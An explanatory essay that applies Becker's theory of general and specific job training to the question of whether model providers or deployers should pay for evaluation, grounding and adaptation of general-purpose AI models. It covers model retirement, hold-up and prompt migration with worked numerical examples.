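# Who pays for deployment-specific alignment when AI models are general purpose

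## The work a deployer has to do, and the economics of job training

A general-purpose AI model is one that a single company trains and many other organisations use for different tasks. The company that trains the model and sells or releases access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is the model provider. A business or public body that uses the model for a particular task for its own users is a deployer. A hospital might use a model to summarise patient notes, while a bank might use the same model to answer questions about mortgages.

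Model providers already spend money on making their models follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and avoid false statements. This does not ensure that a model will behave well in a bank or a hospital, where the facts, the users and the most serious mistakes are different. Deployment-specific alignment is the further work needed to make a general model behave as intended in one particular use. The deployer can do this work and pay for it, or the provider can do part of it and recover the cost through its prices. If neither does it, the people who receive wrong answers suffer the consequences.

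Economists have long studied a similar problem in job training. When a worker learns a skill on the job, worker and employer may both gain, either could pay, and the worker may later take the skill elsewhere. The standard analysis separates general training, which raises a worker's productivity equally at many firms, from specific training, which raises it more at the firm that gives it. This distinction is a good place to start because it ties who pays to who can collect the return, though the analogy with AI needs its own argument.

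### A travel agency and its chatbot

A travel agency might put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about cancellations. A customer whose father has fallen ill asks, eleven days before departure, whether she can get a refund on a flight and hotel she booked together. The right answer depends on the airline's fare rules, the hotel's deadline, the agency's own fee and perhaps the consumer law of the country where she lives. A general model can write a fluent reply that would suit an average agency, but she needs one that fits her booking under today's terms.

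Getting there takes three kinds of work. The first is evaluation, which means testing the deployed system on the agency's own task, users and failure cases, both before and after launch. Model providers themselves concede the need for this. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) distinguishes "frontier evals", which the company's researchers use to measure a model across many domains, from "contextual evals", which an organisation builds around one product or workflow. OpenAI says frontier evals cannot reveal everything that matters for a specific workflow in a specific business.

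The steps OpenAI recommends show what a deployer has to pay for. A small team of technical staff and subject experts writes down what the system is for, marks each decision point and collects dozens of example inputs with the outputs it wants. The team then reads 50 to 100 outputs from an early version and lists the types of error and how often each occurs. At the travel agency, this means taking people off the refunds desk to write example answers and read bad ones. The team next tests the system under conditions close to real use, including rare cases where mistakes would be expensive. A second AI model can grade answers in bulk, though an expert has to keep auditing its grades. After launch, the team samples real conversations and sends the doubtful ones to an expert. OpenAI says it has seen these practices work but gives no measurements, and it adds that definitive processes have yet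 to emerge.

Deployers also have to pay for testing more than once. In a guide for developers, OpenAI calls such tests essential to reliable applications, especially when a developer upgrades or tries a new model. In the same guide, OpenAI gives notice that its Evals platform, which hosted such tests, would shut down on November 30, 2026. Deployers that had built their tests there would have to run them somewhere else.

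Grounding bases the model's answers on trusted material, usually by retrieving documents for it to answer from. When the customer asks about her refund, the agency's software looks up her booking, finds the airline's and the hotel's current terms, and passes her question and the relevant passages to the model. Most of the expense is in setup and upkeep, which include connecting the booking system, replacing outdated terms, and deciding which document prevails when two conflict.

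Adaptation changes the model's behaviour for one use through instructions, tools, filters or further training (fine-tuning). The agency might instruct the chatbot to state the fee first and to hand cases of illness to a human. It might also add a refund calculator, block any message that promises a refund without a calculation, or fine-tune the model on several thousand old conversations. Each of the three kinds of work informs the others. When an evaluation finds wrong answers about hotel deadlines, someone traces them to an old document and adds the case to the next round of tests. OpenAI describes the dataset that accumulates this way as hard to copy, which will matter when deciding which of these investments count as specific.

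### Three benchmarks for underinvestment

Whether the agency spends too little on this work depends on the benchmark, and there are at least three. The first is the amount that would be best for the agency itself. The second is the amount that would maximize the joint profit of the agency and the model's provider, which includes what the provider gains when its model works well for the agency. The third and broadest is the amount that would be best for everyone affected, including customers and other businesses that might learn from the agency's work without paying for it.

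Hypothetical figures show how far apart the benchmarks can be. Suppose the agency can buy testing in rounds that cost 10 each, and each round catches fewer serious errors than the one before. The agency benefits from fewer complaints and mistaken refunds, the provider from heavier use of its model and a better reputation, and customers from avoiding losses for which nobody would have compensated them.

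| Round of testing | Cost | Gain to the agency | Gain to the provider | Gain to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Second | 10 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 10 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Fourth | 10 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

An agency that maximizes its own profit buys two rounds, since the third would cost it 10 and bring in 7. That is one round short of the joint-profit benchmark, because the third round is worth 11 to the agency and provider together. It is two rounds short of the welfare benchmark, because the fourth round is worth only 5 to the two companies but another 6 to customers.

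The remedies differ too. If the agency buys a single round because its managers don't know what errors cost them, better information would help, and nobody would need to compel the agency to test more. The two companies could arrange the missing third round themselves, for example through a discount for deployers that test. The fourth round is harder to arrange because the customers who would benefit have no part in the companies' contract. Their losses are third-party harm, meaning harm to someone other than the provider or the deployer. So a finding that most deployers test very little would not by itself show which kind of shortfall exists, or whether there is one at all.

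### Becker's model of general and specific training

The older view of job training, which the economist Arthur Pigou argued for in 1912, was that firms lack good incentives to train because trained workers can leave for employers who use the skill without having paid for it (recounted in Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999, *Beyond Becker*). Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, reached a different conclusion by asking what happens to the worker's wage.

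He begins with a competitive labour market in which nobody trains. Each firm hires until the wage equals the worker's marginal product, which is what one more worker adds to the firm's receipts. Training breaks that equality in any single period, since the firm may lose money on a trainee now and make it back later. Over the whole employment, though, competition still forces the present value of what the firm receives to equal the present value of what it spends. If all the training happens in the first period, the condition is

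MP₀ + G = W₀ + C

Here MP₀ is what the trainee could have produced in that period by working instead of learning, and W₀ is the trainee's wage. C is the cost of training, including the output lost while the trainee learns. G is the present value of the worker's output minus wages after training. It is the firm's entire return on the training, so how much the firm is willing to pay depends on it.

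With perfectly general training, G is zero. Becker's examples are a machinist trained in the army who finds work in steel or aircraft firms, and a doctor who interned at one hospital and is just as useful at another. Rival employers will offer wages up to the worker's new productivity, and the current employer has to match them, so it earns no return on the training. The equation then reduces to W₀ = MP₀ − C, which means the trainee pays the whole cost by accepting a low wage while learning.

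Suppose a course costs 10 and adds 15 to what a worker produces, at this firm and every other. After the course, the worker's wage rises by 15. A firm that paid for the course would lose 10 and gain nothing, so it refuses. But the worker can offer to take 10 less in wages during the course, then earn 15 more afterwards and come out 5 ahead, so the training still happens, as it should given that it adds more than it costs.

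This is also Becker's answer to the worry about poaching. Unlike an unpatented invention, which competitors can take from the firm that made it, a skill can be used only with the permission of the person who has it, so that person has a reason to pay for it. His cautionary example is the American military, which paid much of the cost of general training and then paid skilled people less than civilian employers did. It recruited trainees easily but lost large numbers of them afterwards. Well over 90 per cent of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

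Specific training works differently because it doesn't raise the wage a worker could earn elsewhere. A new employee who learns how one company's departments fit together becomes more valuable only to that company. Becker puts hiring costs in the same category, along with the money a firm spends on learning what its employees are good at, provided it can keep the findings from competitors. A sensible worker won't pay for training that doesn't raise their wage, so it seems the firm should pay the whole cost and keep the whole return.

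A firm loses its return on specific training when workers quit. Suppose the same course, which costs 10 and adds 15, is now completely specific to the firm, and half of the trainees leave after taking it. The firm collects 15 only from those who stay, so it expects 7.5 per trainee, which is less than the cost, and it doesn't train. If q is the share who quit and r is the raise the firm gives after training, it trains only when (1 − q)(15 − r) is more than 10. With no raise, it trains only if fewer than a third of trainees quit.

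But the firm can influence q. If a raise of 3 cuts quitting from 50 to 10 per cent, the firm expects 0.9 × 12, or 10.8, and trains. The result depends on how strongly workers respond to the raise. If the same raise cut quitting only to 20 per cent, the firm would expect 9.6 and would still refuse to train.

Becker adds that a job paying more than workers could get elsewhere attracts more applicants than the firm has places, so the firm can ask trainees to bear some of the cost through a lower starting wage. The trainee's wage is then W₀ = MP₀ − (1 − a)C, where a is the firm's share of the return, so each side pays the same fraction of the cost as it receives of the return. In the example, the firm's expected return of 10.8 is four fifths of the total of 13.5. The rule applies only loosely here, because Becker's equilibrium leaves no surplus and this example does, but it would put about 8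 of the cost on the firm and 2 on the trainee.

Quitting is also more wasteful with specific training than with general training. When a worker with a specific skill quits or is laid off, the skill stops producing anything, because no other employer can use it. Sharing the return on the training gives both the worker and the firm something to lose if the job ends, so Becker expects quits and layoffs to be rarer among specifically trained workers.

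Whether a skill is specific to one employer depends on the labor market as well as on the skill itself. In an isolated company town, every skill is specific to the town's one employer because the worker has nowhere else to use it. An enforceable long-term contract would have the same effect, and firms would then pay for training of all kinds. Becker notes that American courts tended to regard such contracts as involuntary servitude, and that a contract can fix a worker's hours far more easily than the quality of the work. Other skills, such as carpentry in construction, are useful across a single trade. The trainee usually pays to learn these because no one builder can be sure of collecting the return.

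In Becker's case of general training, the trainee gets all the gain. If nobody outside the labour market is harmed, the same amount of training is therefore best by all three benchmarks, which are the trainee's own interest, the joint interest of trainee and firm, and the general welfare. Acemoglu and Pischke point out that in Becker's model, workers get too little general training only when they lack the money to pay for it, and the remedy is better loans. A general subsidy would lead workers who can already pay to train too much.

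### Promises, bargaining and wasted separations

A trainee who pays for training by accepting a lower wage has to trust the employer, who controls the working day and can promise instruction but then assign ordinary work. Acemoglu and Pischke argue that courts are of limited help, because much of what a trainee needs is advice, practice and attention from experienced colleagues, which are hard to specify in a contract. Reputation helps only a little, because outsiders see little of what happens inside a firm and can't easily tell whether a former trainee's low earnings reflect poor teaching or poor aptitude. In Germany, outside bodies and works councils check what apprentices learn, which makes the employer's promise easier to believe. Without some such check, a worker may refuse training that would have been well worth the lower wage.

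Specific training brings a different danger, which economists call hold-up, where one party renegotiates after the other has made an investment it cannot use elsewhere. Suppose a trained worker produces 115 for the present employer and could earn 100 elsewhere. If the worker helped pay for the training, the employer can push the wage down towards 100, because the skill has no other buyer. If the employer paid, the worker can threaten to leave unless the wage rises close to 115. Anyone who foresees this will hesitate to invest. Hashimoto and Yu (1980), in *Specific Capital, Employment Contracts, and Wage Rigidity*, argue that both sides therefore want to fix future wages beforehand, perhaps by tying them to economic indicators that stand in for productivity. The indicators are imperfect, so wages are too rigid and some loss remains.

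In *Firm-specific human capital as a shared investment* (1981), the economist Masanori Hashimoto showed how that loss affects the division of costs. Booth and Zoega (2000), in *Why do Firms Invest in General Training?*, summarize his finding that the right sharing rule gives both parties a reason to invest and makes it less likely that a quit or a layoff will destroy the skill. Hashimoto (1990) restates the reasoning in *The Japanese Labor Market in a Comparative Perspective with the United States*. The employer knows more about what the worker is worth inside the firm, the worker knows more about what other firms would offer, and each side gains by distorting what it knows.

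Suppose the worker and employer have fixed the wage at 107. If another firm offers 110, the worker leaves a job in which they produce 115, and 5 is wasted. If business slows and the worker is now worth 105 to the employer, the employer ends the job to save 2, although the worker can produce only 100 elsewhere, and 5 is wasted again. Changing the wage to 112 in the first case or 102 in the second would have kept them together. But a worker can invent an outside offer and an employer can falsely claim that business is bad, and neither can easily check the other's claim. A wage near 100 makes layoffs rare but quits common, and a wage near 115 does the opposite. The expected waste is smallest at some wage in between, where both sides collect part of the return and so have reason to bear part of the cost.

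Hashimoto adds that the parties can spend money on making their information more believable. In his model, a flexible wage contract is worth as much as an ideal contract minus a loss that grows with the errors in what the two sides can agree on. Better information reduces this loss, which makes each unit of skill worth more and encourages training. More training gives both sides more reason to invest in information. Hashimoto uses this to explain why Japanese firms put so much time into joint consultation with their workers. This explanation is a hypothesis about two countries that differ in many other ways, and the mechanism does not depend on it.

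### Why firms pay for general training after all

Becker predicted that firms would never pay for general training, but they do so often enough to need explaining. Acemoglu and Pischke point out that workers' lack of cash cannot explain this on its own. In a competitive market, a firm that paid to train a poor worker would still have to pay the full market wage afterwards, so it would lose the money it spent on training. For firms to pay, the market itself has to be imperfect in a particular way.

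In their model a worker with an amount of training τ produces f(τ) at any firm, earns w(τ), and costs c(τ) to train. The firm's profit on the worker is the gap f(τ) − w(τ). If workers cannot invest for themselves, the firm trains up to the point where

c′(τ) = f′(τ) − w′(τ)

so that the last bit of training costs exactly what it adds to the gap. Under perfect competition f and w are equal, the right-hand side is zero and the firm does not train. When wages rise less with skill than productivity does, the right-hand side is positive and the firm pays, even though every other employer could use the skill. Acemoglu and Pischke call this a compressed wage structure. In their phrase, it turns general skills into "de facto specific skills".

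A firm that pays workers less than they produce will fund general training only if the training widens that gap. Take a worker who produces 100 and earns 80, and a general course that costs 10 and raises output to 115. If the wage rises to 95, the firm's margin stays at 20, so it has no reason to pay for the course. If the wage rises only to 84, the margin grows from 20 to 31, and the firm will pay as long as nearly everyone stays. Booth and Zoega find that this condition is easier to meet than it may sound. A worker on a piece rate of 80 per cent would go from earning 80 to earning 92, so the wage would be no more compressed in percentage terms than before, but the firm's margin would still rise from 20 to 23. That gain of 3 is too small for the firm to fund this course, but it would fund one that cost 2.

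Several features of real labour markets hold down the outside wage. Changing jobs is slow and costly, which leaves a surplus for worker and employer to bargain over. Other employers often cannot tell how much training a worker has had, or how able they are, so they bid cautiously. Minimum wages and union pay scales raise pay at the bottom, so a firm can make its least productive workers more productive without paying them more. General skills may also be worth more when combined with specific ones. Acemoglu and Pischke give the example of knowing a piece of software, which is much more valuable when the employee also knows the division's exact goals.

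Training still falls short of the right amount, for two reasons that do not arise in Becker's competitive market. First, suppose the wage in the example rises from 80 to 86. The worker gains 6 and the firm gains 9, so neither will pay the training cost of 10 alone, although together they would gain 15. A contract that fixed both the wage and the training in advance would solve this. Second, suppose 60 per cent of trainees later move to similar employers on similar pay. The worker still gains 6, but the present firm can expect only 3.6. Their combined gain of 9.6 is less than the cost, so even a perfect contract between them would not fund the training. The rest of the gain goes to the next employer, who did not sign the contract. Acemoglu (1997), in *Training and Innovation in an Imperfect Labour Market*, proves the general result that future employers capture part of the gain from general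 training and investment ends up too low.

Policy also becomes less straightforward. The usual remedy for a spillover, a benefit of one party's spending that others receive without paying, is a subsidy. But if nobody can observe the training, a firm may keep the subsidy and train no more than before. Certifying skills makes promises to train easier to enforce, so workers become more willing to contribute to the cost. It can also discourage employers from paying, because some pay only when rivals can't see what their workers have learned. Acemoglu and Pischke conclude that policies have to be judged case by case.

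### What the labour-market evidence shows

German apprenticeships are the best-documented case of firms paying for general skills. The curriculum follows a national pattern and apprentices sit an outside examination, so their skills are useful to other employers. Acemoglu and Pischke rely on a 1991 survey of training firms. On average, an apprentice cost 29,573 marks a year in wages, trainers and materials and produced work worth 11,711, for a net cost of 17,862. Much of that is the time of staff who train only occasionally and would be on the payroll anyway. Without their time, the net cost was 6,340 marks.

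The figures also value an apprentice's work at skilled employees' wages, which may understate what the work is worth if the theory is right. When Acemoglu and Pischke assume that skilled workers produce twice what they earn, and also leave out the cost of part-time trainers, the average firm profits by 5,371 marks per apprentice. Firms with more than 500 employees still lose 7,575 marks. The evidence that firms bear a real cost is therefore strong for large German firms but open to doubt for small ones. In a separate test on German microdata in *Why Do Firms Train?*, Acemoglu and Pischke reject the predictions of the rival explanation that the skills are specific to the firm.

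American temporary-help agencies often train their workers, though they seem to have good reason not to. They send workers to client firms for short assignments, and their annual turnover exceeds 350 per cent. When the US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed 1,002 of their establishments in 1994, 78 per cent offered skills training and 65 per cent taught computer skills. Autor (2001), in *Why Do Temporary Help Firms Provide Free General Skills Training?*, reports that workers usually took the courses unpaid before or between assignments, at no charge and with no obligation to stay. Because they earned no wage during training, they could not have paid for it by accepting a lower one.

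His explanation is that the courses help agencies judge workers' ability. Able workers expect to gain more from training, so they choose agencies that offer it. The agency learns who is good before anyone else does and can briefly pay those workers less than they are worth. The data fit this explanation. Wages were slightly lower at agencies that trained, and agencies facing more local competition were more likely to offer free courses. The wage gap between training and non-training agencies was also narrower in those markets.

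However, the agencies spent little on this training. The industry put the average cost at $118 per trainee in 1995 and $150 in 1997, or 4 to 8 per cent of trainees' wages by Autor's estimate, and computer tutorials were the most common method. The agencies' example shows that a firm will give away cheap general training when it learns something valuable by doing so, but it provides little evidence about who would pay for expensive training. Even the free training falls short of the best amount for society in Autor's model, because each agency trains only up to the point where its own profit is highest.

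## How the economics of training applies to AI models

Becker and the economists who followed him wrote about people, so the implications for AI are deductions from their theory, not their own findings. The AI model corresponds to the worker and the deployer to the firm. The model provider owns the skill, since nobody can use a closed model without the provider's permission. The wage corresponds to the access price, which providers usually charge per million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a little shorter than a word). Training corresponds to any spending that makes the model more useful, whether by the provider before release or by the deployer afterwards.

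### Who should pay for what

Suppose the travel agency spends C on improving its chatbot and gains s a month from it. The provider may then be able to raise the agency's monthly bill by p. The agency's return, Becker's G, is the present value of s − p for as long as the improvement lasts, and it will spend the money only if G exceeds C. How far the provider can raise the price depends on who else wants the improvement.

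A model that follows long instructions more faithfully is worth more to the agency, a bank and a hospital. Its provider can charge all of them more, or win customers from other providers. If the agency had paid for the improvement, it would still have to pay the higher price, so p would be close to s and G close to zero. The provider should therefore pay for such improvements, for the same reason that Becker's trainee pays for general training.

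Teaching the model what the agency's own fare codes mean helps only the agency. No other deployer, including the hospital, would pay extra for it, so the provider has no reason to change its prices. The agency keeps the whole gain and should pay for the training. As with workers, though, either side may end the arrangement. An agency that expects the provider to withdraw the model will spend less on training it. A provider that earns money from the agency's continued use has a reason to bear part of the cost, for example by offering cheap fine-tuning or help with moving to a newer version.

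Most training is partly general and partly specific. A travel agency that teaches a model to read airline fare rules gives it a skill useful to every travel agency, along with some details that matter only in its own booking system. Becker treats such training as the sum of a general and a specific component, and the firm pays a larger share of the cost as the specific component grows.

### Where each investment keeps its value

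In Becker's theory, workers take their skills with them when they leave. But much of what a deployer pays for is not part of the AI model. How to classify it depends on whether it would still be useful to the same deployer with a different model, and whether it would be useful to a different deployer.

The agency's test questions and their correct answers work with any model. In the economics of training, they resemble the firm's property rather than a worker's skill, like a manual the firm keeps when staff leave. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, describe tests, controls and fine-tuning data as the places where a deployer's goals become operational.

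Running the tests also produces findings, such as that a cheap model handles refunds as well as an expensive one. Like the spending of Becker's employers who study their workers' abilities, this spending is specific only if the findings stay private. The agency has an edge while its rivals keep paying for the expensive model, but loses it if the finding gets out. It therefore has a reason to test but no reason to publish, and a rival may pay to discover the same thing. The findings lose most of their value when the provider replaces the model, but the test questions remain usable.

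An index of trusted documents is nearly as durable as a test set, but many indexes depend on a particular embedding model. These indexes let software search by meaning. The embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the software retrieves the passages whose vectors are closest to that of the user's question. A deployer can keep the index when it changes the model that writes the answers, but it has to recompute every vector if the embedding model is no longer available. On December 3, 2025, Google gave deployers six weeks' notice that it would shut down one of its embedding models, text-embedding-004, on January 14. A deployer can also fail to notice that only some of the vectors have been recomputed. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) describes an experiment with two versions of an embedding model that both produce 1,024 numbers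 per passage, so software can mix old and new vectors in one index without reporting an error.

Tests for a whole sector, such as a shared set of questions on consumer travel law, help every firm in it, whichever model the firm uses. They are like training in carpentry in Becker's account, which no single builder can profitably pay for. Becker notes that firms sometimes cooperate to pay for apprentices, and a trade association could fund tests the same way. A provider that wants to sell to the whole sector might also pay for them.

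| Investment | With a different model | For a different deployer | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Keeps its value | Some value if it gets out | Deployer |
| Findings about one model's errors | Mostly lost | Valuable while others use that model | Deployer, if it can keep them private |
| Trusted documents | Keep their value | Little | Deployer |
| Vectors for searching them | Keep their value until the embedding model changes | Little | Deployer |
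| Prompts tuned to one version | Keep part of their value | Little | Deployer |
| Weights fine-tuned on a provider's platform | Lost | Little | Deployer and provider together |
| Tests for a whole sector | Keep their value | High | Deployers jointly, or providers |
| Better instruction-following in the general model | Provider can rebuild it in the next model | High | Provider |

The technical description of an adaptation can be a poor guide to how long the money spent on it stays useful. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 techniques partly by how long the change persists. It lists a common form of fine-tuning as permanent because it alters weights, and treats the documents a system retrieves as context for a request. Yet the documents can be the longer-lasting investment,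 because they remain after the provider withdraws the model and the fine-tuning is lost.

### How prompts and fine-tuned weights carry over

Prompts are the hardest item to classify, because the same words can be sent to any model but may not have the same effect. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a search product from Tursio that turns business questions into database queries. Tursio built the product on GPT-4-32k, and its prompts passed every test on that model. The same prompts passed 98 per cent of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview, which was enough to break the automatic checks in Tursio's software pipeline. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and left out unstated steps, such as sorting by date when a user asked about change "over time". Longer prompts with explicit formatting rules and worked examples brought GPT-4.1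 back to 100 per cent. The team had tuned its old prompts against these tests, so some drop was likely with any other model.

Verint, whose software supports call-centre staff, had an easier time. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a Verint system that answers questions from supplied documents and handles 5.3 million chats a month. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement, so the team tried the existing prompt on eleven candidate models. They ruled out two open-weight models from OpenAI that could not reliably produce the format the product needs. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the same trouble until the team added examples to the prompt. Among the rest, the estimated change in correct answers on Verint's own questions ranged from 9 points worse to 13 points better. The team also tried to improve the prompt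 for one of the finalists, by hand and with automatic tools, but saw no clear gain.

The old prompt carried over well, but Verint needed the tests to find out which models it worked with. Verint could also reuse the tests. People had to grade a sample of answers only once for each test set, and Casey and colleagues could then use those grades to correct errors in the automatic grading of every candidate. Verint's own set had only 51 questions, so the estimates are rough. Qwen3-32B gained 9.8 points, with a 90 per cent interval from about 4 to 16. Both case studies come from companies describing their own products. They suggest that a prompt carries over more easily when it asks for a prose answer based on given documents than when other software has to parse every detail of the output.

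Settings sent with a prompt can also stop working. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to the API version it introduced on October 21, 2026 fail if they include "temperature" or either of two related settings that control how random a model's output is. A deployer that used any of them has to change its code and rerun its tests.

Fine-tuned weights are much more closely tied to one model. A popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. In an example from *Heirloom* (2026), the adapter has 17.4 million weights and the model 1.7 billion. The adapter is trained to correct that particular model's behaviour. When *ReLoRA* (2026) attached an adapter made for Llama 3.1 8B to later versions of the model, every combination performed worse than the adapter did with its original model.

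Deployers can carry some of the value of fine-tuning over to a new model. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) takes the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and adds it to the weights of the next version. This often performs about as well as fine-tuning the new model, and it needs no further training. But it works only if the two models share an architecture, and in one upgrade described in *Heirloom* the new model had fewer layers, mostly of a different kind, and a larger vocabulary. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes a method for moving adapters between models with different architectures, partly because deployers often no longer have the original training data.

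All these methods require access to the weights, which a deployer on a closed platform does not have. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions of that model. OpenAI is also closing self-serve fine-tuning. Existing customers lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027, eight days before OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1, so a deployer whose fine-tuned GPT-4.1 has been shut down cannot use self-serve fine-tuning to train a replacement. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer asked, "So i would have wasted money and compute on it?" The compute is lost, but a developer who kept the training examples can use them again with another supplier.

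### Model retirement as turnover

Becker's firm loses its return on specific training when a worker quits. A deployer loses its return on a model-specific adaptation when the provider retires the model. Suppose an adaptation costs $100,000 and saves $10,000 a month, money is discounted at 1 per cent a month, and the adaptation is worth nothing with any other model. If models last L months on average and retirement is equally likely in every month, the savings are worth

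V = 10,000 / (0.01 + 1/L)

If the average life is 24 months, V is about $194,000 and the deployer has a net gain of $94,000. If it is 8 months, V is about $74,000 and the deployer should not invest, even though the adaptation works equally well. The break-even life is about 11 months.

Actual model lifetimes are not much longer than that. The table counts each lifetime from the version date in the model's name, or from the release date for Gemini, and shows what the same adaptation would save if it were used for that whole time.

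| Model | Life | Notice before the end | Present value of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 months | 2 months | $220,000 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21 months | 3 months | $189,000 |
| GPT-5 | 16 months | 6 months | $147,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 months | 2 months | $130,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 months | 2 months | $113,000 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 weeks | Replaced on the day of the changelog entry | Under $20,000 |

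No deployer has its adaptation ready on the first day. If adapting Claude Opus 4.1 took three months, the deployer had nine months of use left and saved about $86,000, less than the adaptation cost. The Gemini figure is the least certain because Google moved users to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a close successor, and many prompts may have continued to work on it.

Deployers also have trouble predicting how long a model will remain available. According to Google Cloud's *model versions*, Google announces a stable model's retirement date only after releasing the next stable version. Anthropic lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, usually about a year after release, and gives at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule, but on October 14, 2026 it gave three months'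 notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In September 2026 Google told existing users of its Gemini 2.5 models that it would serve the models until further notice. On December 1, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, it announced deprecations and automatic routing that affect those models.

Frequent model replacement costs a deployer less when most of its spending carries over to the next model. Suppose models last exactly eight months and the deployer needs the chatbot for two years. If it has to spend $100,000 on each of three models, its costs have a present value of $278,000, against savings of $212,000. But if $70,000 of the first outlay went into tests and training examples that it can reuse, each later move costs $30,000. The total cost then falls to $153,000, and the deployer gains $59,000.

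In Becker's model, a firm can also reduce quitting by paying more than other employers. The nearest equivalent for a deployer is paying the provider to keep an old model running. OpenAI invites customers to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, and AWS's *Model lifecycle* allows for private arrangements between customers and providers on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for renting out other companies' models. A long contract would protect the deployer better. The American courts' objection to long labour contracts does not apply to software, but providers are reluctant because computing capacity is scarce. Anthropic explains that it retires models to make room for new ones.

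### Hold-up after the deployer has committed

Once the agency has spent $100,000 adapting the model, the provider can raise its price. Suppose a rival's model would serve equally well, but only after another $100,000 of adaptation, and both models have an expected 24 months left. The agency will then accept an increase of up to about $5,200 a month, because the present value of those payments equals the cost of switching. An increase that large cuts the agency's savings from $194,000 to $94,000, which is less than it spent. If the agency expects this, it won't adapt the model, and a net gain of $94,000 is lost.

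The threat shrinks if the agency can take its work to another provider. Suppose the agency has kept its own tests and training examples, so that switching costs $30,000. The provider can then extract at most $1,550 a month, the agency keeps about $164,000 of its savings, and the adaptation is worth making. A deployer therefore has a reason to spend money on making its work portable even if it never intends to switch.

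A deployer that keeps its prompts and tests in its own files also doesn't have to move them when a provider stops hosting them. OpenAI set the same shutdown date for its stored prompts and its hosted tests, and advised customers to move the prompts into their own code.

Posted prices give deployers some protection. A provider that publishes one price for thousands of customers cannot easily charge the agency more because the agency has fine-tuned its model. If the provider raises the price for everyone, it loses customers who have not yet committed. Posted prices therefore provide part of the protection that Hashimoto and Yu attributed to wages fixed in advance.

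The protection weakens towards the end of a model's life. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* sets the rules for models that Bedrock began to offer before September 7, 2026. New customers cannot start using one of these models once it enters its final period, which lasts at least six months. After at least three of those months, users should expect "higher pricing, which will be set by the model provider". By then all the remaining users are committed to some degree, and there are no new customers for a price increase to deter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet entered this stage on December 1, 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* reports that the price was $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the standard price of the newer Claude Sonnet 5.

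A high price for an old model can be a sign of hold-up, but it can also prevent a wasteful retirement. Suppose 150 deployers would each pay up to $10,000 a month to keep a model, and the provider could earn $1 million a month by using the same chips for a newer one. The old model is worth $1.5 million a month to its users, so it ought to stay. At an ordinary price of $4,000, the provider collects only $600,000 and retires it. At $7,000, the provider collects $1.05 million and has a reason to keep it, and every deployer is still better off than without it. We would need figures on the provider's costs to tell which explanation is right, and price lists do not contain them. AWS's rules for models launched since September 7, 2026 have no extended period at a higher price, though they cut the notice to 45 days for some models.

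Several suppliers limit hold-up only if the deployer can use their models. Verint considered models from Anthropic, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, after ruling out many others over bias, licensing, the location of data or the cost of hosting. Casey and colleagues list four regions outside the United States, and in two of them only one of the five finalists, Qwen3-32B, was available. Verint chose it as its main model. It was cheaper than Claude 3 Haiku and answered more questions correctly, so in this case a forced change of model left Verint better off. Benthall and Clark argue that good tests often leave deployers better off too, because a deployer that can measure success may find that a smaller and simpler system is enough. They offer no experiment to support this, but Verint is one example in its favour.

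The same model may also be available from a second host. Microsoft lists March 31, 2027 as the retirement date for its deployments of a fine-tuned GPT-4o version, eleven weeks after OpenAI's own shutdown date. This gives deployers more time, but they still depend on OpenAI's model.

Open weights give a deployer more protection, because a deployer with a copy can run it indefinitely, and no provider can raise the price or withdraw it. But most deployers rent their computers, and a host can drop an open model as easily as a closed one. AWS plans to retire more than twenty open models from Bedrock on March 30, 2027, including versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Deployers can then move the weights, and any fine-tuning they own, to another host or to their own machines, so the cost of moving limits what the host can demand.

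### Where a model is unlike a worker

Employers bid against one another for a skilled worker, who can hold only so many jobs, so the wage rises with the worker's productivity. A provider, by contrast, can run copies of a model for every deployer that wants one. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2024) describes the costs as a very large fixed sum for the initial training, a smaller fixed sum for each area of application and a low cost for each use. If several providers offer similar models, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running them, however much the model is worth to a particular bank. Deployers then receive much of the gain from general improvements, whereas in Becker's competitive market that gain would have gone to the worker.

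Acemoglu and Pischke showed that firms will pay for general training when it raises wages less than productivity. Deployers are in a similar position when a model's posted price does not respond to their own efforts to improve it, which weakens the prediction that they never pay for general improvements. An agency that finds a general fault in a model may gain from reporting it even though every other customer benefits too, but it will still do less to find and report such faults than would be best for all customers.

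Scale also makes the provider the natural payer for work that is too general for any one deployer to fund. Suppose an improvement costs $5 million and is worth $1,000 to each of 20,000 deployers. None of them would pay for it alone, but a provider that can collect a quarter of the $20 million total breaks even. The trainee in Becker's model could not spread the cost of a course over thousands of simultaneous jobs. A large provider is also unlikely to lack the money, which was the only reason for too little general training in that model. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that training Google's first Gemini model cost $630 million.

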